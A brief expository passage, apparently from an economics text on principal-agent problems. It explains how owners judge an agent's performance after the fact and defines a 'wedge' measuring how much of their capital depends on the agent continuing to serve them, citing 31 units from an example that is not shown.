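To judge whether an agent serves them well, owners have to look at its returns, its costs and the choices it made when their interests conflicted with someone else's. This evidence mostly arrives after the decisions, but owners can know the wedge beforehand. It measures how much of their capital depends on the agent continuing to do what they want. In the example, that is at least 31 units, even if the owners would have made every decision so far the same way.
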